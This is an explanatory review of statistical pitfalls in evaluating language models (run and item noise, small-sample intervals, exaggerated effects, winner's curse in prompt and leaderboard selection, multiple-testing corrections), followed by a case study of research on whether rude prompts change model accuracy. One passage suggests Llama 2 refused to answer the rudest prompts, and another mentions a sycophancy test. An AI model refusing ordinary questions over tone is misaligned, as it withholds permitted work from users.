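In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured item noise and run noise for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs of each. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 79.7% of the problems, so there was little run noise to remove. For the median model, even unlimited runs would narrow the 95% interval by only 14%. The table applies that model's split between the two kinds of noise to a score of 82%.

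| Questions | Runs of each | Answers to mark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±7.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±6.7 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±6.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±3.4 points |

Answers from repeated runs of the same problem form a cluster, so five runs of 99 problems do not give 495 independent answers. Zhou and colleagues found that treating them as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems.

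Consistency between runs can also give false reassurance. In simulated data, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* found agreement of 0.91 to 0.94 across five runs, where 1 is perfect, for every combination of prompt and model. Yet only 67.5% of the variation in the ratings came from the texts the models rated.

Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the item noise but none of the run noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of noise for a very large number of model pairs and found that run noise was usually larger. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to about eight points, and doing both reduces it to between two and four.

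Wang compared different models rather than different wordings, but the result should carry over, because the set of hard questions probably varies no more between two wordings given to one model than between two models. The result depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. On one dataset, run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most models, which partly explains why they found so little run noise.

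In *One Run Is Not Enough* (November 2026), Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho show how much a model's score on a single question can vary from run to run. They wrote 100 questions based on university statistics courses and put 41 of them to OpenAI models 100 times each, a method they call a Monte Carlo protocol. Each response earned up to three points, for completing the task, getting the right answer and producing code that ran. They measured a question's instability as the standard deviation of its scores, scaled so that 0 means the same score every time and 1 means half the responses got full marks and half got none.

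For GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, instability reached 0.99 on medium-difficulty questions about charts and 1.00 on hard questions about fitting predictive models, so the result of a single run on these questions is close to a coin toss. On easy questions about preparing data, instability was zero. In one example, the task was to fit a regression and write down the resulting model, and 51 of 100 runs failed to address statistical significance.

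The study measures run noise precisely but provides little information about item noise. Its results for each category rest on a handful of questions, and the full set of 100 contains only one hard question about preparing data. The models are also old, since the team ran the experiments between March and June 2025, and the team does not claim that the instability carries over to newer ones. They do say that their central finding, that a single run is an unreliable basis for evaluation, does not depend on a particular model, but four models from one company cannot establish that. A single run is unreliable for judging one unstable question, but the average over several hundred questions can be steady even when the model answers many of them correctly only about half the time.

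### Miller's recommendations

Miller's paper is the usual starting point for this kind of analysis. It has five recommendations:

- Report a standard error with every score.
- Use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups.
- Reduce run noise by averaging several answers to each question, or by using the model's probabilities directly.
- Compare models question by question, not by their overall scores.
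- Calculate power before running the test.

The second way to reduce run noise applies to multiple-choice tests in which the model answers immediately. A language model assigns a probability to every option before it picks one, so a researcher can remove the randomness by scoring each question by the probability assigned to the correct answer. This does not work if the model reasons in writing before it answers.

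Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove run noise. For example, a model's chance of being right might be spread evenly between 0 and 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 100%. This removes the run noise but triples the item variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 at either setting, so the researcher has only converted run noise, which more runs could have reduced, into item variance, which they cannot reduce.

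Miller makes an exception for studies of the model at the new temperature. This exception would cover robustness experiments such as the one Faghih and colleagues ran with the randomness switched off.

The paper also suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. This comes from an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models with 80% power, assuming no run noise. With the run noise that Miller assumes elsewhere in the paper, the same comparison would need about 3,900 questions with one run per question, or about 1,260 if ten runs were averaged.

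### Intervals for small samples

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation is poor with fewer than a few hundred questions and usually makes the intervals too narrow. Tests this small are common because expert-written questions are expensive.

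They checked this by simulation, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers compute by repeatedly resampling their data, also fell short of 95%.

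Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternative intervals for a single model's accuracy. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy. Its centre is about where the score would be if the model had given two more right answers and two more wrong ones. The Bayesian interval is calculated by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely, then updating that assumption with the results. Both intervals are available in standard software and came close to 95% coverage at every sample size tested.

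| Correct answers | Standard interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 41 of 50 (82%) | 71.4% to 92.6% | 69.2% to 90.2% |
| 50 of 50 (100%) | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 97 of 100 (97%) | 93.7% to 100.3% | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 79.6% to 84.4% | 79.5% to 84.3% |

At 82% accuracy, the choice of confidence interval makes little difference, even with 50 questions. The choice matters near 100%, where the standard interval can have zero width or extend past the maximum score. Such scores are no longer rare, since many current models score above 95% on common tests.

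Bowyer and colleagues call the undercoverage "a fairly catastrophic failure". That seems too strong for coverage of 92.5% instead of 95%, particularly when Qiu found coverage of 51% for intervals that ignored shared templates. The largest simulated sets had 100 questions, so "a few hundred" is a rule of thumb, and the paper deliberately avoids naming an exact threshold. But the Wilson interval takes one line of code and performs no worse in large samples, so there is little reason not to use it.

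For clustered questions and paired comparisons, only Bayesian methods designed for those cases came close to the right coverage in small samples. They had an advantage in these simulations, because the data came from the statistical model they assumed. When the team generated accuracies from a different distribution, the Bayesian intervals for a single language model were too wide in small samples, though they generally covered the true value at least as often as the standard intervals.

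## Why do small samples make reported effects look larger than they are?

A small sample makes an estimate less precise but does not by itself bias it upward. Suppose rewording questions truly lowers a model's accuracy by two percentage points, and a thousand teams each measure the drop on their own 50 questions. Many estimates will be far off, with some teams finding a ten-point drop and others a rise, but the average will be close to a two-point drop.

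The inflation comes from selection. If the teams publish only their statistically significant results, or if one team runs many tests and reports the largest drop, the average reported drop will be well above two points. Small samples make this worse because their estimates vary more, so the most extreme ones are further from the true effect.

### Errors of size and direction

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose a way to work out how misleading a study's significant results would be. The researcher uses outside evidence to assume a plausible true effect, then calculates what would happen if many teams repeated the study. Besides power, the calculation gives two figures. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their direction, divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point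 the wrong way.

Suppose that, for the teams above, rewording changes the result on 10% of questions, with 6% going from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The variance of the change per question is 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02², or 0.0996, so the standard error with 50 questions is √(0.0996/50), or about 4.5 points. A result is significant only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, or 8.7 points, from zero. The true drop is two points, so a team can find a significant drop only if chance adds at least 6.7 points.

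If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 7% of the teams get a significant result. Ignoring sign, those results average 10.6 points, which is 5.3 times the true effect. About one in nine of them has the wrong sign, suggesting that rewording helps the model. The table shows results for the same two-point effect in larger studies.

| Questions | Smallest significant change | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
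|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7 points | 7% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 200 | 4.4 points | 15% | 2.8 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 29% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 52% | 1.4 | Under 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 81% | 1.1 | Under 0.1% |

With 50 questions, the bell curve is a rough approximation, and it makes the study look better than it is. Under the exact version of McNemar's test, the smallest significant result is six changes that all go the same way, a difference of 12 points. Power falls to about 1.6%, and every significant estimate is at least six times the true effect.

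Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs when it is below 10%. Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well under one point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from this survey would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

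Choosing the true effect to assume is the hard part. A researcher can't use the study's own estimate, because it may be inflated. For paraphrasing, a reasonable starting point is a change in accuracy of five points or less, which Faghih and colleagues found to be typical. A 15-point drop measured on 50 questions could still be real, but it is more likely to be a smaller effect exaggerated by chance.

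Gelman later wrote in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he recommends Type S and M error calculations to others but would not typically use them, because they still summarise data by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising because the original article firmly recommends the calculation. This disagreement is about whether researchers should run the calculation routinely, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which holds wherever people use statistical significance to choose which results to report.

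It is less clear how much selective reporting has inflated published results on language models. If publication depends on significance, small studies should report larger effects than big ones. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 2019 comparisons based on human ratings. Larger studies reported slightly smaller effects, but the correlation was weak (−0.07) and not significant (p = 0.32).

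### The gap between the best and worst wording

Many robustness studies test several wordings or formats and report the gap between the highest and lowest scores. On average, this gap is too large even if the researcher reports every result, because it uses only the two most extreme scores.

Suppose a model is 80% accurate whatever the format, and a researcher tests each of ten formats on a new random sample of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of four points. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the gap between the best and worst formats averages about 12 points even though format makes no difference. The gap would average about 15 points with 20 formats, and about four points with ten formats and 1,000 questions each. Readers therefore can't compare gaps from two studies that used different numbers of formats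 or questions.

In practice, researchers usually put the same questions in every format. This makes the gap smaller because much of the sampling error cancels out, as in a paired comparison. Only questions the model gets right in some formats and wrong in others can produce a gap. If any two formats give different results on 10% of the questions, half in each direction, the gap averages about seven points, which is still large for formats that are equally good overall.

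A better measure subtracts the variance that chance would produce from the variance of the scores. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) does this for models' verdicts on paraphrased moral questions. In the ten-format example with fresh questions, chance alone gives a variance of 4², or 16. If the ten scores had a standard deviation of five points, their variance would be 25. Subtracting 16 leaves nine, so the real differences between formats would have a standard deviation of about three points. With shared questions, the researcher should subtract less, because the formats share part of the noise. In the version where 10% of results differ, the researcher should subtract five instead of 16.

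Any measure of how much answers differ has a similar problem if it cannot fall below zero, because random variation between runs can only push it up. *Compared to What?* (2026) handles this by pooling a model's answers to the original and altered prompts, shuffling them between the two groups 10,000 times, and checking how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. Some alterations to medical prompts had larger effects than chance would explain, but no larger than an ordinary paraphrase had. An effect larger than chance therefore shows that the model is sensitive to changes in the prompt, but doesn't show that the particular thing the researcher changed matters.

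### Choosing the best prompt

The highest of several noisy scores is, on average, too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. It affects anyone who tries several prompts on a test and reports the best one's score on that same test.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect in a simulation where every candidate prompt had a known true accuracy of about 59.6%. They compared two systems on the same 500 questions. One system always had three candidate prompts, while the other had between three and 50. Each system's reported score was the highest that any of its prompts achieved.

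| Prompts tried by the second system | Average overstatement of its score | How often it appeared better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

When the second system had 50 prompts and the first had three, the second almost always appeared to win, only because it had more chances to be lucky. The same bias should appear in reverse when a robustness researcher tries 50 rewordings of a prompt and reports the one with the lowest score. This would overstate the drop by a similar amount, even if none of the rewordings did any harm.

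Zhang and colleagues propose a reporting method called SIREN to avoid this. It repeatedly splits the test questions in two, uses one part to set each prompt's weight, and scores the weighted mix on the other. In the simulation, its average error was at most 0.3 points. It also never produced a false winner, but partly because a system counted as the winner only when the two systems' 95% intervals did not overlap, which is a much stricter rule than comparing two scores.

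The team then tried the method on real models, using the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They tested 176 combinations of the two subjects, 11 open models, two automatic methods for improving prompts and four search budgets. The reporting methods used different questions from the search. On average, the best prompt's score exceeded the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08.

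These real-data figures are weaker evidence of a winner's curse than they appear. The reference value is the accuracy of a rule that picks a prompt at random, with somewhat better odds for higher-scoring prompts, rather than the true accuracy of the best prompt. With the team's setting, a prompt that scores 35% is only about 10% more likely to be picked than one that scores 25%. The reference is therefore close to the average of all the prompts, and a good prompt can beat it without luck. When the team compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for reporting the best prompt and 0.24 for SIREN. The simulation shows that the curse can be large when many prompts are equally good, but this experiment does not show that it was large for these models.

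### Choosing the best model

Leaderboards have the same selection effect, because the model at the top is partly there by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the top model's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down to match the size of the full benchmark.

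The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest values came from the two benchmarks with 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, just as halving the width of a confidence interval does. Inflation is also larger when models are similar in ability, because only then is their order decided by luck. On the pooled LiveBench test, which had 318 tasks and a clear leader, the inflation was about 0.1 points.

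On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair tasks, two of 173 systems tied for the top score of 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Those seven leads are, on their own, poor evidence that the new leaders were better than the systems they overtook, though they may have been.

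Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Over 200 random splits, the top-ranked model's score was too high by 2.38 points on average before the correction, and the error was 0.73 points afterwards. The correction accounts only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes, not for variation between runs.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how often the top-ranked model is actually the best. It draws new sets of test prompts from data calibrated to six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The top-ranked model was the best in only 0% to 58% of cases, depending on the task. The paper then uses a method called Multiple Comparisons with the Best to list the models that could plausibly be the best. These lists contained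 between eight and 35 models, and included the best one in at least 95% of repetitions.

The winners may still be good models despite the low percentages. If 20 models are almost equally accurate, the true best will rarely finish first, but whichever model does will be almost as accurate. In robustness research, the practical problem is with claims that depend on exact ranks. For example, a study may report that rewording the questions changed which model came first. If drawing new questions with the original wording would change the winner about as often, the result is little evidence that wording matters.

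Selection can also happen before a model reaches a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, before it released Llama 4. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how much stronger the evidence for a lead has to be when the model was picked from several variants. Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so testing 27 of them is less likely to produce a lucky high score than testing 27 unrelated models. In their scenarios, the 27 variants needed the same correction as between five and 19 independent ones. But the small size of leads is often a bigger problem than hidden selection. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 were too small to be significant even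 without any correction for it.

### Testing many perturbations

Testing many comparisons for significance creates a similar problem. A researcher who tests five perturbations on four datasets with three models makes 60 comparisons. If no perturbation has any effect, about three comparisons will still be significant at the 0.05 level. If a paper reports only those three, they will look like solid findings.

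There are three common corrections, which the invented p-values below illustrate. Each p-value has to be no higher than a limit.

| Perturbation | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude remark | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Typing errors | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Paraphrase | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Reordered options | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
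| Extra spaces | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for every test, so only the rude remark passes. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It divides 0.05 by five for the smallest, by four for the next and so on, and stops at the first failure, so the typing errors pass too. Both corrections keep the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%, and Holm's is never stricter than Bonferroni's. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied both to the same candidate decision rules, and one rule passed only Holm's.

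The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, as *Incoherent Values?* (2026) explains. It finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value, so four of the five perturbations pass. This suits a broad search for effects worth testing again. *JudgeSense* uses Holm's correction for its four main comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg for the many individual results, which it treats as exploratory.

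Correcting for multiple comparisons sometimes changes little. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested whether models are more likely to point out an error when the text that contains it has a different role label. The effect was significant in 10 of 12 combinations before Holm's correction and in 9 after it. The result that lost significance was a rise of 23.3 points, which shows that even a large effect can be doubtful in a small sample.

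Whether a result survives correction for multiple tests also depends on which tests the researcher counts together. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a test for sycophancy (models' tendency to agree with the user), reports that one of its results fails if every comparison in the paper counts but passes if only the main hypotheses do. The paper uses the narrower grouping, arguing that a correction should not penalise researchers for repeating a test or adding checks. That is reasonable, but choosing the grouping after seeing the results is itself a form of selection. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by fixing its groups before looking at any p-values.

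Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. When *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* applied Bonferroni to 40 pairs of models, the significance threshold rose from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, and each comparison needed about 2.1 times as many questions. Holm's correction recovers little of the lost power. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated right-or-wrong scores and found that Holm detected the best condition 21.9% of the time, compared with 21.0% for Bonferroni.

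Corrections for multiple testing reduce false positives, but they worsen the exaggeration of real effects because an estimate has to be larger to be significant. If the two-point drop measured on 500 questions is one of 20 tests, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for significance to 4.3 points. Power then falls from 29% to about 5%, and the exaggeration ratio rises from 1.8 to 2.4.

Measuring the chosen effect again on new questions removes the exaggeration, because the luck that helped it get chosen does not affect the new results. A researcher with 1,000 questions could use 500 to find the most harmful of 50 rewordings and the other 500 to measure how much harm it does. The standard error is about 1.4 times as large as it would be with all 1,000 questions, but the estimate is no longer too high on average. The new questions must be independent of the old ones, so variants of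 the same templates would not work.

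## What happened when a one-model result was tried on other models?

The claim that rude prompts make language models more accurate came from a test of one model on 50 questions. Several teams have since measured the effect of tone on new questions and on ten other models, and the original researchers have repeated their experiment.

### The original experiment

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, history and science. They asked each question in five tones, adding a phrase in front of it for every tone except neutral. A very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers ran all the questions ten times in each tone.

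Average accuracy rose as prompts became ruder, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 81.4% for polite, 82.2% for neutral, 82.8% for rude and 84.8% for very rude. Eight of the ten pairs of tones differed significantly.

With 50 questions, each question counts for two percentage points, so the accuracy gap between very polite and very rude prompts is two questions. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which searches the web and writes reports, produced both the questions and the answer key. Errors in the key for two questions could create or hide an effect of this size.

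### Runs treated as the sample

Dobariya and Kumar tested significance with a paired t-test, which divides the average difference between two conditions by its standard error. They chose it because the same questions appeared in every tone, but they paired runs rather than questions. The test compared scores from the ten very polite runs with scores from the ten very rude runs, so its sample size was ten and its standard error came from how much the score varied between runs.

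The scores varied very little between runs. Every very polite run scored 80% or 82%, so the average of 80.8% means that six runs had 40 correct answers and four had 41. GPT-4o would produce this pattern if it always got the same 40 questions right and the same nine wrong, and its answer to the remaining one varied. If it had an 81% chance of getting each question right, its score would typically have varied by almost six points between runs. Because the runs were so alike, the standard error of the four-point gap was only about 0.6 points, which made the gap look too large to be chance.

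The test shows that GPT-4o gave consistent results across runs on these 50 questions. It measures variation between runs but not between questions, so it provides no evidence about other questions. A hundred runs would have made the p-values even smaller without adding any questions. *The Politeness Paradox*, a United Nations University article, counts the experiment as 2,500 data points, but that is the number of answers, not the number of independent observations.

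A test over questions gives a very different result. If exactly two questions changed, both from wrong to right, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.5, and the 95% interval for the four-point gain runs from about −1.4 to +9.4 points. If four questions improved and two got worse, the p-value would be 0.69. These figures are approximate because an average over ten runs can include questions that changed in only some of them. Still, no plausible pattern makes a net gain of two questions out of 50 strong evidence.

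Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, show that results from a few questions can mislead, however many times a model answers them. They gave a dated snapshot of GPT-4o 198 very hard science questions, 100 times with each of two openings: "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". The success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one opening on one question, and 63 points higher with the other opening on another question. Both differences were far larger than chance would produce.

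Across all 198 questions, these differences largely cancelled out. But if a 50-question dataset had happened to include the five questions that most favoured one of the openings, those five alone would have created a gap of almost five points, and repeated runs would have reproduced it. This would have been hard to predict. In *Prompting Science Report 3*, a later study of threats and offers of payment, Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to tell in advance which questions would benefit from which prompt.

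The first report also tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same company. The researchers counted the questions that each model got right in more than half of its runs. GPT-4o did four points better when ordered (p = 0.065), but GPT-4o mini did 6.6 points better when asked politely (p = 0.006).

### The same experiment four months later

In February 2026, the original researchers ran GPT-4o on their 50 questions again, with ten runs in each tone. Their follow-up paper, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), has the same main title as the first and reports the results alongside tests of three other models. The GPT-4o rerun is close to a direct replication, although neither paper identifies the snapshot it used.

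| Tone | Original study | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The steady rise from polite to rude disappeared. The gap between the two extremes shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, or a fifth of one question. The follow-up describes GPT-4o's sensitivity to tone on these questions as weak and attributes most of the differences to noise.

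Two comparisons were still significant when tested over runs, and one of them contradicts the original study. GPT-4o did significantly better with neutral prompts than with very polite ones in 2025 (p = 0.0024), but significantly worse in 2026 (p = 0.023). Each test may correctly describe its ten runs, but a p-value calculated over runs evidently does not even show how a model of the same name will do on the same questions a few months later.

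The reason for the change is unclear. OpenAI may have been serving a different snapshot by then, or something else about the service may have changed. Ten runs made close together cannot measure either kind of variation.

### The same models on more questions

Tests of three other models on the 50 questions gave little evidence about whether the effect of tone generalises. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano scored above 97% in every tone, so there was almost no room for tone to make a difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 84% with neutral prompts and 92% with very rude ones, a difference of four questions. Even if only four answers changed, all in the same direction, the exact p-value would be 0.125.

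The follow-up also used 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects, and added a flattering tone and a threatening one. The table gives average accuracy for four of the seven tones.

| Model | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
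| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

For GPT-4o, the advantage of very rude over very polite prompts was 0.2 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, very rude prompts did eight points better than neutral ones on the small dataset but 3.9 points worse on the larger one. A result from 50 questions was a poor guide to other questions, even for the same model.

Dobariya and Kumar again tested most of these differences across runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in all ten runs, which left too little variation for a run-based test, so they used McNemar's test across questions instead. This would have been the better choice for all four models. In that test, the 3.9-point loss from very rude prompts remained significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.015), as did larger losses from threats and flattery.

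Some other results would also be statistically significant in a test over questions. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points compared with neutral prompts. Even if as many answers as possible had changed in both directions, the standard error over 570 questions would be about 2.8 points, so the drop is too large to be sampling noise. The 1.3-point gain that threats produced in Gemini 2.5 Flash is much less certain because it amounts to only seven or eight questions. The follow-up suggests that tone may switch a model between modes of reasoning, but calls this explanation speculative.

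A third paper, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions, this time asking them to reason step by step. It also used new opening phrases of similar length. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 87.8% and 89.0% across all seven tones. Rude prompts did best and neutral ones worst, although neutral had been its best tone in the previous paper. Very rude prompts did slightly worse than very polite ones.

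The new phrases also change more than the tone. The rude phrase tells the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately, which conflicts with the instruction to reason step by step. Any effect could come from the demand for brevity rather than the rudeness.

The largest accuracy gap in that paper was again in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which scored 88.2% with neutral prompts and 85.3% with rude ones. It got 25 questions wrong only when the prompt was rude. The totals imply that it got eight wrong only when the prompt was neutral, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.005. However, these are the best and worst of seven tones, and the difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs, which requires a p-value below 0.0024.

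### Three more models and 1,446 questions

The most informative test by another team came two months after the original paper. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, each from a different company. They asked 1,446 questions from six subjects in three tones, using opening phrases from the original study. Like Dobariya and Kumar, they ran every question ten times in each tone, but they averaged the ten results for each question and calculated their intervals from those averages.

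The direction mostly reversed. In the 36 comparisons of very rude prompts with another tone, the other tone did better in 27, the very rude prompts did better in five, and four were ties. The comparisons share questions and use each very rude score twice, so they provide less evidence than 36 independent tests would.

Only four of the 54 comparisons (six subjects, three models and three pairs of tones) were significant, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about three. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral ones in three of the four, and very polite prompts did worse than neutral ones in the other. All four were in philosophy or law. The paper did not correct for multiple comparisons, and none of the four would pass a Bonferroni correction.

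The paper's table contains some errors. The paper's formula makes every interval symmetric around the measured difference, but four of the 54 printed intervals are not. In anatomy, for example, the table lists GPT-4o mini as scoring 1.23 points higher with very polite prompts than with very rude ones, with an interval from −1.33 to 5.28. That interval is centred on 1.98, which is also the sum of the model's other two anatomy differences (0.25 and 1.73), so the interval is probably right and the 1.23 a misprint. By the same reasoning, a difference of 1.73 points for Llama 4 Scout in anatomy should probably be 0.25. In the other two cases, a sign appears to be reversed. None of these errors affects which results are significant.

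Cai and colleagues conclude that tone effects become negligible when they pool the subjects into sciences and humanities. That is true of Gemini 2.0 Flash but less clearly of Llama 4 Scout. On the 1,015 humanities questions, very rude prompts lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.9 points compared with neutral ones (interval 0.7 to 3.1). The p-value is about 0.0015, which would pass a Bonferroni correction for the 18 pooled comparisons, so the effect in Llama may be small but real.

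The pooled results are good evidence that these three models do not benefit from rudeness as the original model did, at least on questions of this kind. For every model in both subject areas, the 95% interval for the advantage of very rude prompts over very polite ones extends no higher than 1.3 points, well below the four-point gain in the original study.

### The earlier claim that rudeness does harm

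The best-known result before the original study conflicted with its finding. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and concluded that impolite prompts often perform poorly. Their English tests used 5,700 MMLU questions, more than a hundred times as many as Dobariya and Kumar used.

Even on this larger dataset, the harm from rudeness depended on the model. GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% with the politest prompt and 51.9% with the rudest. Llama 2 70B fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, but it still scored 51.3% at the second-rudest level, so almost all of the drop came at the rudest. GPT-4 did no worse with the rudest prompt (76.5%) than with the politest (75.8%). In 2025, Dobariya and Kumar cited these GPT-4 figures to argue that their own result was not entirely out of line with the earlier study.

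GPT-4's lowest and highest scores, 73.9% and 79.1%, came from neighbouring politeness levels in the middle of the scale, while its scores at the two extremes were almost the same. This suggests that particular words mattered more than politeness. Each level had only one prompt for this task, so even a large number of questions could not separate the effect of politeness from the effect of wording.

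The two studies also used different degrees of rudeness. The rudest English prompt in the earlier study called the model a "scumbag", which is much harsher than "You poor creature". Llama 2's score may have dropped so sharply at that level because the model refused to answer. In another of the study's tasks, it often declined to answer the rudest prompts, and a refusal on MMLU would normally count as a wrong answer. A version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions and decline requests still scored 51.2%.

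### Five models in three languages

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) collected 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts fell into five categories: friendly, deferential, blunt, condescending and plain commands. The highest-scoring category depended on both the model and the language. In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with friendly prompts, Llama 3 with blunt ones and GPT-4o mini with plain commands. In Hindi, Claude and Llama both scored highest with deferential prompts.

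The exception was Spanish, in which all five models scored highest with blunt prompts. This is the closest the study comes to a general result, but it comes from one set of 100 prompts per category, and other blunt Spanish prompts might not have the same effect.

The study does not directly test the original claim, because it did not measure accuracy. Its quality score averages eight automatic measures, including grammar, readability, conciseness and the similarity between neighbouring sentences, so a fluent answer can score highly even if it is wrong.

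The abstract also repeats the problem the study set out to correct by stating that polite prompts improve average response quality by up to 11%. That figure appears to come from one model, Llama 3 in English, and from the tone of the earlier conversation rather than the prompt itself. Averaged over the five models, friendly English prompts scored lowest of the five categories (0.595) and plain commands scored highest (0.628).

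### What is settled

Rude prompts do not make language models more accurate in general. On the larger datasets, very rude prompts beat very polite ones by less than a point in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, made no difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and lowered accuracy in several other models, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Politeness does not help every model either. Tone clearly can matter, but a user would have to test the particular model to learn which tone to avoid.

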